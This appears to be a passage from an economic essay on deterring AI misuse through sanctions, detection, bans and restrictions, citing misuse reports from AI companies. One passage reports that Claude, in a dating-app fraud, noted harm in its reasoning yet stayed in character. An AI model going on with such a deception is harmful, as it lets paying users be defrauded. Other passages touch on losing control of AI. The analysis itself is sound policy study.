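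Polinsky and Shavell separate the errors that lead to this. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities investigate someone, *a* the chance that they then wrongly clear a guilty person, and *c* the chance that they wrongly punish an innocent one. With a fine *f*, a person will offend only if the gain exceeds

*p* × (1 − *a* − *c*) × *f*.

If *p* is 50% and the fine is $10,000, the threat is worth $5,000 without errors. If the wrongful acquittal rate *a* and the wrongful conviction rate *c* are both 20%, it falls to $3,000. A 20% wrongful conviction rate weakens deterrence as much as a 20% wrongful acquittal rate. Wrongful convictions also discourage people from lawful activities that might bring them under suspicion.

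A heavier penalty can make up for errors in identifying offenders, but it also harms innocent people more when they are wrongly punished. The authorities could try to restore the original threat by raising the fine to about $16,700, but an innocent person's expected loss would then rise from $1,000 to about $1,670.

### When offenders are very rare

Even an accurate detector may flag mostly innocent people if offences are rare. Suppose that one in every 100,000 sessions with an AI model is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of malicious sessions while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent ones. In 100,000 sessions, it would probably flag the malicious one and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 0.1% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent session in 100,000.

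By the formula above, this detector would be an excellent deterrent if each person used the AI model for only one session, because offending raises the chance of a flag in that session from 1% to 99%. Over many sessions, though, false flags add up. If the errors are independent, an innocent person who has 100 sessions has a 63% chance of at least one flag, and someone who offends in one of those sessions has a 99.6% chance. If a single flag brought punishment, offending would therefore add only about 36 percentage points to the risk of punishment. After 1,000 sessions, it would add almost nothing.

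Flags are more useful for deciding where to look next. Suppose 100 of 10 million sessions are malicious, and a detector flags 99 of them along with about 100,000 innocent ones. If a further check confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the others, 89 real cases and about 1,000 false ones remain. Another check of the same quality leaves 80 real cases and 10 false ones, so eight out of nine accusations are correct.

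This improvement lowers detection from 99% to 80% and requires someone to examine 100,000 flagged sessions. At five minutes each, that would take one person more than 1,000 eight-hour days. The calculation also assumes that the checks make mistakes independently, but if a novelist writing about hackers fools the first check, the same novelist may well fool the next two.

### Why better detection can backfire

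The chance of punishment, so far a fixed number, actually depends on what the punisher believes, and that belief depends on how everyone else behaves. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem, with cyberattacks between states as the main example.

One of several potential attackers gets a chance to strike and decides whether to take it. The defender then gets an unreliable signal of whether an attack occurred and who was responsible, and decides whether to retaliate. Retaliating against the culprit benefits the defender and retaliating against an innocent party harms it, so the defender retaliates only when sufficiently sure who attacked. An attacker strikes if the gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation. That added risk is again the difference between the risk when guilty and the risk when innocent, but now each attacker's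 risk depends on the other attackers.

The defender can go wrong by missing an attack, by seeing one that never happened or by blaming the wrong attacker. Baliga and colleagues find real cases of each:

- Iran did not notice for more than a year that the Stuxnet computer worm was damaging its nuclear centrifuges, and blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.
- In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had in fact hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack.
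- In 1998 the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for intrusions that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and the United States sent a strike team there. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender will suspect that attacker more and everyone else less. The others then have less to fear, so they attack more often too. American authorities believe the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a natural suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures earlier.

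An invented example in the paper shows how this can make better detection weaken deterrence. Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are equally likely to get an opportunity to attack it. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who is responsible. The table gives the probability that Iran misses an attack, or sees one that looks Israeli or Saudi, before and after it improves its ability to detect Israeli attacks.

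| Actual attacker | Iran misses it | Looks Israeli | Looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, an attack that looks Saudi is certain to be Saudi, and one that looks Israeli has a 76% chance of being Israeli. Iran is confident enough to retaliate in both cases, which deters both countries from attacking when they have little to gain. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%.

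After the improvement, Iran notices every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. If Israel and Saudi Arabia kept behaving as before, an attack that looked Saudi would have only a 38% chance of being Saudi. Iran would no longer retaliate after such an attack, so Saudi Arabia could attack at every opportunity without fear of retaliation. With more Saudi attacks, the chance that an Israeli-looking attack was really Israeli would fall from 76% to 62%, and Iran would have to stop retaliating against Israel too. Both countries end up attacking at 100% of opportunities, up from 65% before the improvement, even though Iran now misses fewer attacks.

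Better evidence about who attacked can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States is prepared to retaliate when an attack seems to come from North Korean servers, and then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack containing the snippet is certainly North Korean, but an attack from the same servers without it now seems less likely to be, so the United States becomes more hesitant to retaliate. In the paper's numerical example, the snippet appears in a quarter of attacks, and in the new equilibrium the attacker strikes a third of the time instead of a quarter.

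Despite these results, a defender can still benefit from learning more. In the model, it always helps to reduce false alarms, to detect additional attacks whose perpetrators are identifiable, or to improve detection without changing how well the defender identifies attackers. Missing an attack is better than detecting it and suspecting the wrong party, because false suspects make every other signal less trustworthy. Learning more can hurt when the new detections are unusually hard to attribute, or when the defender starts to demand too much certainty.

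The model assumes that attackers know how good the defender's information is, and that the defender is reluctant to punish the innocent. An authority that did not care whom it punished would not hesitate, but its punishments would deter less, for the reason Polinsky and Shavell give. Baliga and colleagues point out that the defender could equally be a judge facing several suspects, so the result also applies to actors other than states. A company that starts flagging many more suspicious users but cannot tell them apart could run into the same difficulty.

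A defender against cyberattacks who can commit to a policy in advance should sometimes retaliate less when the evidence is ambiguous, and should concentrate on the attackers who are easiest to deter. Wolitzky told MIT News that if the first instinct is always to retaliate against Russia and China, North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, recommends responding aggressively when the information is good and admitting that some attacks will go unanswered. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, by Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), finds that a defender who cannot attribute attacks perfectly can sometimes still deter an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate.

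### Knowing, proving and reaching

Investigators may know who carried out an attack and still be unable to punish the attacker, either because they cannot prove it to others or because they can prove it but have no power over the attacker.

The first difficulty is often determining who is responsible. Experts suspected that the Chinese government was behind Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American computer networks in the early 2000s. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* notes that the intruders might also have been Chinese civilians acting on their own, or another country that had altered its digital footprints. Tracing an attack to a computer in China would not have shown which explanation was true, and each called for a different response.

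A government may know who attacked it but be unable to prove it, because the best evidence may be secret. The evidence might be an intercepted call or a report from an informant in the attacking country's intelligence service. Publishing it could expose the source, but if the government withholds it, allies and courts have to take the accusation on trust, and the attacker can deny everything with little consequence.

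Even strong public evidence may not lead to a trial. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six GRU officers over the Olympics attack and several others. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens, so the charges have little effect on officers who stay in Russia, beyond restricting their foreign travel. The teenagers of 1998 were much less dangerous than the GRU, but they lived where the authorities could reach them.

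The success rates of these steps multiply. If investigators identify 80% of attackers, can prove half of those cases and can reach a quarter of those proved guilty, only 10% of attackers face punishment. Identifying every attacker would raise the figure to 12.5%, while doubling the share within reach would raise it to 20%. Spending on forensics may therefore achieve less than an extradition treaty.

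Different sanctions require different steps. A criminal conviction requires all of them, but a company closing an account needs to know only which account was responsible, not who owns it. A government that retaliates in secret doesn't need public proof, but it must still threaten something the attacker values. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may be more aggressive online than the United States because it has no comparable technology industry for others to disrupt in retaliation.

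### Getting offenders to report themselves

The offender usually knows the most about an offence, so sometimes the easiest way to detect it is to give the offender a reason to confess. Many laws already do this. Drivers who leave the scene of an accident generally face a separate charge, and American companies that release hazardous substances can be fined or prosecuted for failing to report the release, on top of any penalty for the release itself.

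Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that a lower penalty for those who report themselves need not weaken deterrence. A company will report a violation if the penalty for reporting is equal to, or very slightly below, the sanction it would expect if it stayed silent. The expected sanction for violating the rule is then essentially unchanged, so the same companies will choose to violate it as before.

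Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 300 break a safety rule. Inspectors examine 20% of companies at $500 each, and the penalty for a violation is $10,000. Without self-reporting, they examine 200 companies for $100,000 and find 60 of the 300 violations. Each violator's expected penalty is $2,000.

If companies that report themselves pay just under $2,000, all 300 violators report, and the inspectors have to examine only 20% of the other 700 companies. Those 140 examinations cost $70,000. The authorities spend less and learn of every violation instead of one in five, which may give them time to limit the damage. Total penalties remain about $600,000, but 300 companies pay a small, certain amount instead of 60 paying a large one. Companies that dislike risk would pay slightly more than $2,000 for that certainty.

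The discount must not be too generous. If the penalty for a reported violation were only $500, a company that gained $1,000 from breaking the rule would break it and confess. Inspections must also continue after the reports arrive, even though they might look like a waste of money because, in this example, they would find only companies that had obeyed the rule. If the examination rate fell to 5%, the expected penalty for staying silent would fall to $500, and nobody would pay nearly $2,000 to report.

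Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that the savings depend on how enforcement works, and that under some methods there may be none. Reporting can also have costs that the model leaves out. A company that admits to a dangerous fault may expose itself to lawsuits from victims who would otherwise never have learned what harmed them, so the total cost of confessing could exceed the expected penalty for silence. An offender whom the authorities have almost no chance of identifying or reaching will not confess even if the penalty for confessing is very small. Self-reporting is therefore more promising for a company under inspection than for an anonymous hacker abroad.

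## What changes when harm cannot be undone or compensated?

Murder is irreversible, yet societies control it mainly by punishing it. They do not lock away kitchen knives or require a permit to be alone with another person. Irreversibility alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to restrict an act in advance.

According to Shavell, the law treats murder, robbery and theft as it does because such crimes are hard to deter. Many offenders have little money and many are never caught, so the law relies on prison and punishes attempts as well as completed crimes. However, someone caught with a concealed pocket knife, or at a very early stage of a plan, may face no penalty because the expected harm is small. Shavell adds that less legal deterrence is needed where conscience and the fear of disgrace already restrain people, as they presumably do with murder.

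Punishment works tolerably well for murder because few people want to kill, prison deters some of those who do, and a killer usually kills only one or a few people. Making murder impossible would burden everyone. The finality of death makes each murder worse, but it does not make would-be murderers less afraid of prison. Punishment becomes inadequate when irreversible harm is also very large, spreads faster than anyone can respond, or is caused by people who do not fear punishment.

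### Four properties of catastrophic harm

People who call a harm irreversible may mean that nobody can undo it, that nobody can pay for it, that it happens too fast to interrupt, or that it destroys the institutions that would punish it. The worst imaginable AI disasters have all four properties, but each weakens sanctions in a different way.

Curl and Rozenshtein consider prevention more valuable when a harm cannot be undone, such as election interference, since voters cannot "un-vote". But permanent harm need not weaken deterrence or even rule out compensation. The owner of a burned warehouse, for example, can build another with money from the arsonist or an insurer. The main problem is that if a penalty turns out to be too low, the authorities can raise it for future offenders but cannot repair the harm already done. This matters most when a single offence could do more harm than society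 can bear.

Compensation can fail because the responsible party is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay what it owes, as in Shavell's example of a cinema owner after a fire that kills many people. The harm may still be reversible. If a small company's AI agent scrambled a hospital's records, the company might owe more than it owned, even if technicians could eventually rebuild every file. Compensation can also fail because money cannot replace what the victim lost. In that case, the threat of prison or a very large payment may still deter the offender.

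Speed matters because a fast harm may be impossible to interrupt. Curl and Rozenshtein contrast fast harms, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a fake video that spreads in the last days of an election campaign, with slow ones, such as declining trust in information. They argue that prevention may be essential if remedies would arrive too late. But the threat of punishment can still deter some harms that are too fast to interrupt, just as laws against shooting people deter some shootings even though police can't stop a bullet.

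Speed is more dangerous when the harm spreads by itself. A computer worm that doubles the number of machines it has infected every hour would grow from one machine to about 1,000 in 10 hours and about a million in 20. Arresting its author would not slow it down. Nor would an arrest slow the spread of a contagious pathogen or recall copies of stolen model weights.

Finally, punishment requires somebody who can impose it. People who plot to overthrow a government expect punishment only if they fail, because if they succeed they will control the courts. Suppose a plotter values success at $10 million and considers punishment as bad as losing $10 million. If the plot has a 60% chance of success, the expected gain is $6 million and the expected loss is at most $4 million, so the plotter goes ahead even if the state punishes every failed plot. If the chance is only 30%, the expected gain is $3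 million and the expected loss is $7 million if failure is always punished, so the plotter is deterred. Defences that lower the chance of success therefore also make the threat of punishment more effective.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a catastrophe in which humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Afterwards, there might be no court able to penalize the company responsible. Any sanction would have to come earlier, either as a penalty for dangerous conduct or, as Weil proposes, as punitive damages after a near miss.

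### A catastrophe in numbers

In the earlier comparison test, sanctions controlled online fraud better than a restriction did because they deterred 900 of 1,000 would-be offenders. Suppose instead that only 10 people want to commit an offence, but that each could do $50 billion of damage. Three of them are undeterrable, a larger share than among the fraudsters, because people willing to cause a disaster may also be willing to die or go to prison for it. Monitoring interrupts half of all attempts. Sanctions then leave expected harm of

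3 × 0.5 × $50 billion = $75 billion.

If a restriction stops 99% of attempts and there are no sanctions, all 10 offenders make an attempt and on average 0.1 of them get through, so the expected harm is $5 billion. The restriction is better unless it blocks more than $70 billion of lawful benefits.

The size of the harm does not by itself determine which approach works better. If only one of the 10 were undeterrable and the restriction stopped only 90% of attempts, as in the fraud example, sanctions would leave $25 billion of harm and the restriction would leave $50 billion. The restriction works better in the catastrophe case because more offenders ignore the threat of punishment and because it stops a larger share of attempts.

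The size of the harm matters more for how much society should pay to add a restriction to existing sanctions. In the fraud example, adding one was worth at most $450,000. Here it would reduce the expected harm from $75 billion to $0.75 billion, so it is worth adding at any cost below $74.25 billion. Even if the three undeterrable people were skilled enough to get past the restriction half the time, it would still avert $37.5 billion in expected harm.

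Sanctions alone would do as well as the restriction alone only if monitoring interrupted about 97% of attempts, or if no more than 2% of would-be offenders could not be deterred. One such person in a group of 10 would be 10%, five times that limit.

Expected harm can also be misleading for such rare events. A bank that suffers thousands of small frauds can predict its yearly losses fairly well and set money aside for them. In the catastrophe case, if attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 87.5% with sanctions alone, just under 10% with the restriction alone, and about 1.5% with both. If one disaster could destroy the society that has to pay for it, these probabilities are more informative than the average loss.

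### The value of waiting

An argument for temporary restrictions goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it with a tract of wild land that somebody may develop now or later. Because development cannot be undone, preserving the land for now keeps both choices open until people know more about what it is worth. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open option value, or sometimes quasi-option value to distinguish it from another concept also called option value.

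Suppose a new technology would bring a benefit of 10 a year for two years. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case using it in the second year causes a loss of 200. Tests will show whether it is dangerous at the end of the first year, whether or not anyone is using it by then.

| Decision | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, with the ability to stop | 20 | 10 | 19 |
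| Start now, without the ability to stop | 20 | −180 | 0 |
| Wait for the tests | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Society should start using the technology now if it can stop later, because waiting would lose the first year's benefit for nothing. Otherwise it should wait. The danger is the same in both cases, and the recommendations differ only because of whether anyone can act on the test results.

In Fisher's account, the option value is the average result of choosing after the truth is known, minus the best average result of choosing beforehand. Someone who decides about the second year after seeing the tests uses the technology only if it is safe, which gives 10 if it is safe and 0 otherwise, for an average of 9. Someone who must decide without seeing them would lose 10 on average by using it, so the best choice is not to use it, which gives 0. The option value is therefore 9. Option value can never be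 negative, because a person can always ignore new information, and it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

An irreversible project may be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. For example, if the possible loss were 150, starting now without the ability to stop would bring an average gain of 5, enough to pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but waiting would bring 9. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, explains that an irreversible project has to be better than waiting, not just better than never going ahead. Some irreversible projects meet that standard. If the possible loss in this example were below 110, starting at once would be better than waiting.

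The OECD notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty in the meantime. It also cites a study of forests in Costa Rica, by Bulte and colleagues, in which option value (the value of keeping a choice open until more is known) mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. A government that holds back an AI system in order to learn more should therefore be able to name the tests it is waiting for and the results that would lead it to lift the restriction.

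### How fast to adopt a dangerous technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a technology, such as generative AI, that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which might be unable to abandon language models even after it became clear that the models harm learning.

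In the model, a sector should adopt the new technology when

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss.

As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that there will not be one, so the expected harm from adopting the technology tends to fall. The sectors with the least potential for harm should therefore adopt it first and the others later. Under fairly weak conditions, adoption should start slowly and then speed up.

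Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a new technology that initially has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half of the sectors using the technology unable to switch back to the old one. By their updating rule, 20 years without a disaster would lower the 20% estimate to about 8%, and 40 years would lower it to about 3%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

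Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage from misuse would exceed the technology's benefits. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster improvement makes a disaster worse. Rapid growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices a smaller share of the total. When the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption.

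Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using it could slow them down. What Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox could also do this, by letting low-risk sectors adopt the technology and barring the others until it has a longer safety record. Acemoglu and Lensman largely set aside taxes imposed after a disaster, partly because the threat of such a tax may not be credible. Once a disaster had happened, companies would already have stopped using the technology wherever they could, so collecting the tax would not change which technology they used.

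These results assume that society learns about the danger just by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption about wild land. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that the case for delay can reverse if people discover AI's harms only by using it. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 a year but has a 25% chance of also doing 50 of damage a year, and that one year of full use would reveal which is true. The first year brings an expected loss of 2.5. In the second year, society keeps the technology only if it is safe, for an expected gain of 7.5, so adoption is worthwhile overall. If society could not stop, the expected loss would be 2.5 in both years.

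A small trial can be worth running even if it cannot be undone, but trials are better at revealing common faults than rare disasters. In the earlier example with a possible loss of 200, an irreversible trial at a tenth of full scale would be worth 8.1, provided that it revealed whether the danger was real. But Gans assumes that a smaller trial is less likely to expose a problem. If the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of doing so, a year without a visible problem would lower the estimated probability of danger only from 10% to about 9%, and full use would still not be worth the risk.

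*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) considers a company that is too willing to take risks and may know more than the regulator. It allows for learning both from use and from the passage of time. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is a cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, adjusted as evidence arrives. A company may go slower than the cap to keep its options open, and society also benefits from that caution. The paper leaves open where to set the cap and how to enforce it.

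### The costs of precaution

Preventing one irreversible harm can cause another. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where acting early may permanently waste money and waiting may allow irreversible warming. Similarly, if AI is delayed, patients could die before a treatment arrives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only the interests of people alive today, Bostrom finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

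In the two-year example, suppose the technology would save patients who cannot wait, so its first-year benefit is 25 instead of 10. Starting now would then be worth 15 even with no way to stop, while waiting would still be worth 9. Those who favour precaution cannot assume that the status quo is safe.

One reply is that Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. Future generations would lose everything in an extinction but much less from a delay of a few years. Bostrom acknowledges in an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the analysis leaves out important factors that an overall judgement would have to consider. Even without those factors, the best course in the analysis is often to build the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. That pause would itself be a restriction, imposed when it might do the most good.

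Pausing may also be less safe than it looks. Gan distinguishes the danger of developing a stronger model, which a pause removes while it lasts, from the danger of having existing models in use, which still builds up every month. In a scenario based on estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Doing safety research first, and continuing it during later development, lowers the risk to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The 8% figure depends on safety research being productive enough, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection such research provides.

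Restrictions also depend on lawmakers' predictions, which may be wrong. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the letter was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a lot.

That experience is only weak evidence against the letter, because a few years can easily pass without a rare disaster even if the risk is real. By Acemoglu and Lensman's updating rule, three years without one would lower an initial estimate of 20% only to about 18%. Sanctions also require foresight, since a company will not take care to avoid a liability it does not foresee. A speed limit requires less foresight than a ban on particular uses, because it can apply before anyone knows what form the harm will take. The regulator still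 has to judge how cautious to be, and a limit that is too strict delays harmless uses along with dangerous ones.

Restrictions can be too broad even when lawmakers have identified a real danger. A deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording made with AI, could mislead voters just before an election, too late for anyone to correct it, and the election result could not be undone. Hawaii and California passed laws against election deepfakes, but Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts blocked the laws because their breadth could also discourage parody and satire.

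Supporters of prevention can answer that many restrictions are much narrower. Shavell's example is a tollgate that keeps trucks with hazardous cargo out of a tunnel but lets other traffic through. He observes that safety regulators tend to focus on measures whose value is fairly clear. Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox is similarly selective, although it works only if the regulator has some idea which sectors are most dangerous. For AI, this argument favours restricting a few capabilities that could cause extreme harm over restricting everything that someone might misuse.

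Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening society's defences where possible instead of trying to keep dangerous capabilities away from everyone. Restrictions encourage people to find ways around them, may require a powerful authority to enforce them, and can remove useful capabilities along with harmful ones. Better ventilation and faster vaccine development would limit the harm from an engineered pathogen, and AI systems can find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. Such measures can make an otherwise catastrophic harm small or slow enough for sanctions to be adequate. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise note that faster adoption can be best if society has other ways to prevent misuse. But Curl and Rozenshtein acknowledge that defence is not always available. For example, they see no alternative to limiting who has nuclear weapons and deterring their use.

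## Can monitoring and account bans replace limits on what AI models will do for users?

Fraud, propaganda and most hacking involve many acts that each do limited harm, so sanctions can in principle control them. The company that runs an AI model is also well placed to catch offenders, because most people use models that run on the company's computers, where it can record everything they ask for.

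With that record, a company might let its model answer almost anything and close the accounts of people who abuse it. The large AI companies do not go that far, and it is unclear how many refusals they could safely drop with good monitoring.

### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company deals with users who may be planning violence. Automated systems first scan what users write and how they behave. Some are classifiers, which sort text into categories such as harmless and threatening, and others check for material already on a blocklist. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case to others for closer review.

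If the offence is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, assessing the risk against set criteria and consulting mental health experts about the hard ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user has not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time.

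Companies also warn one another, because a user banned by one can move to another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an example in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. After finding one fraud, Anthropic shared details with other AI companies whose models the fraudsters were using, and with Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the fraudsters' apps.

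The more a mistake would hurt an innocent user, the more evidence a company should want before it acts. Refusing one request wastes a few seconds of the user's time, closing an account may mean they lose months of work, and a police visit can be frightening. Human review catches false flags, but it takes time. In one theft that Anthropic describes, the thieves went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a reviewer who opened the case the next morning could have closed the account but not prevented the theft.

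### What a ban costs the offender

Suppose a fraudster pays $200 for a subscription and uses it to steal $5,000. Even if the company catches every fraud the day after the money arrives, a ban costs the fraudster at most $200, so the fraudster still makes $4,800. Prosecution could deter the fraud. If the fraudster considers a conviction as bad as losing $100,000, about 5% of these frauds would have to end in conviction.

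Without prosecutions, a ban has to work by interrupting the fraud or by keeping the fraudster out afterwards. Let *s* be the chance that the company closes the account before the money arrives, and *k* the cost of setting up an account, including the subscription, the time and any false identity. An attempt is worthwhile if

(1 − *s*) × $5,000 > *k*.

If *k* is only $200, the company has to stop more than 96% of attempts in time to make fraud unprofitable. If new accounts are harder to open and *k* is $1,500, it has to stop only a little over 70%.

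How much a ban incapacitates an offender depends on how long it keeps them out. Someone who misuses the model for *t* days before each ban and needs *r* days to regain access is active for *t*/(*t* + *r*) of the time.

| Days before each ban | Days to get back in | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 91% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 3 | 30 | 9% |

If a company takes a month to detect and ban an offender who can return three days later, the ban prevents very little misuse. Faster detection helps, but it prevents only half of the misuse unless the company also makes it harder for banned users to return.

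Professional offenders seem to return quickly after a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic closed a pool of accounts that the Chinese company Alibaba was using for distillation (training one model on another's answers), the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Bans probably work better against an amateur who has one account, tied to a real phone number and bank card, and would not know where to buy another.

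### Three operations that Anthropic stopped

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they do not represent ordinary misuse, but they show how far an operation can get before a ban.

In the fraud case, an app studio in China used Claude to fill more than 20 dating apps with invented people. American users paid for messages, believing that everyone they met was human. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio used more than 4,700 fake personas to send about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people. It also hired real people to appear on video calls when a customer grew suspicious. Anthropic traced the operation to the studio, banned the accounts of the studio and its employees, and warned the other companies involved. Anthropic does not mention any arrests or any refunds for the victims.

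A limit on what Claude would say could hardly have prevented this fraud. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed that the customer was paying for a deception. In a few conversations, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for example when a customer disclosed a serious illness, but it stayed in character. A rule strict enough to block the fraud would also have blocked honest companion apps. Investigators could recognize the fraud because they could examine thousands of conversations together with the accounts behind them.

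In the influence case, a French advertising agency called LKM Company used Claude to write and rewrite stories for about 70 fake news sites. More than 300 fake accounts on X supported the sites. The agency registered the sites in mid-2025, so they had probably existed for several months before Anthropic acted. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, often slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers, but hardly anyone read them. Anthropic removed the account and published the agency's name, though it could not confirm who had paid for the articles. For a business with other clients, that publicity may be a harsher penalty than the ban.

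The hacking case did more lasting damage because it exposed people's political opinions, which cannot be made private again. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks in Europe. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. From one campaign platform, the hacker took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, then set up a service on the dark web where anyone could look up people linked to a particular political movement. Anthropic disrupted the hacking campaign but does not name the hacker.

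The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, which give a customer's software access to Claude at the customer's expense. A ban would therefore cut off the customer whose key the hacker had stolen, and the hacker would not lose even a subscription fee.

Identifying offenders does not always help either. Anthropic traced another hacking campaign, against roughly 50 organizations, to a group in Hunan, China. It worked out that two members were undergraduates and that one was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. Anthropic could close the group's accounts, but its members, like the Russian officers whom the United States charged over the Olympics attack, live where American courts cannot easily reach them.

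### Why a count of bans is not a detection rate

Anthropic caught all these cases, and a larger collection is also limited to cases it caught. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) summarizes a study of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts it banned for hacking that year, chosen because they had enough detail to classify (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*).

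We cannot tell from the study what share of hackers' accounts these 832 represent. If they were 80% of the accounts hackers were using, about 200 escaped, but if they were 1%, more than 80,000 did. Nor can we tell from a rise in bans from one year to the next, because either misuse or detection may have increased.

The same problem affects the study's most striking result. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the likely damage. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, though they also saw more users asking for help inside networks the users had already entered.

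That shift matters for bans whatever its size. About two-thirds of the 832 accounts used Claude to write malicious software, and only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. The company has much more time to interrupt someone who is still writing the software, and may not have attacked anybody yet, than someone who is already inside a network. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers moving from basic prompting to systems of several autonomous AI agents, which would shorten the time further.

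A company may also see only a small part of an operation. In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that originated in Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains that the accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel, which published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026), the institute's website dated from February 2025, and its operators had used ChatGPT only for isolated promotional posts. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had generated the site's articles. The campaign seems to have reached few people, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each of its Telegram channels. The ban took away a writing tool but left the website, the index and the channels in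 place.

Companies learn of some misuse only because outsiders report it. Anthropic discovered one Russian propaganda operation, which fed stories to a radio station in the Central African Republic, after a tip from a research project called All Eyes on Wagner. Such tips could be used to estimate a company's detection rate. If journalists and police independently uncovered 50 people who misused a model, and the company had already banned 20 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 40%. The estimate would be too high if careless offenders are easier for everyone to find than careful ones.

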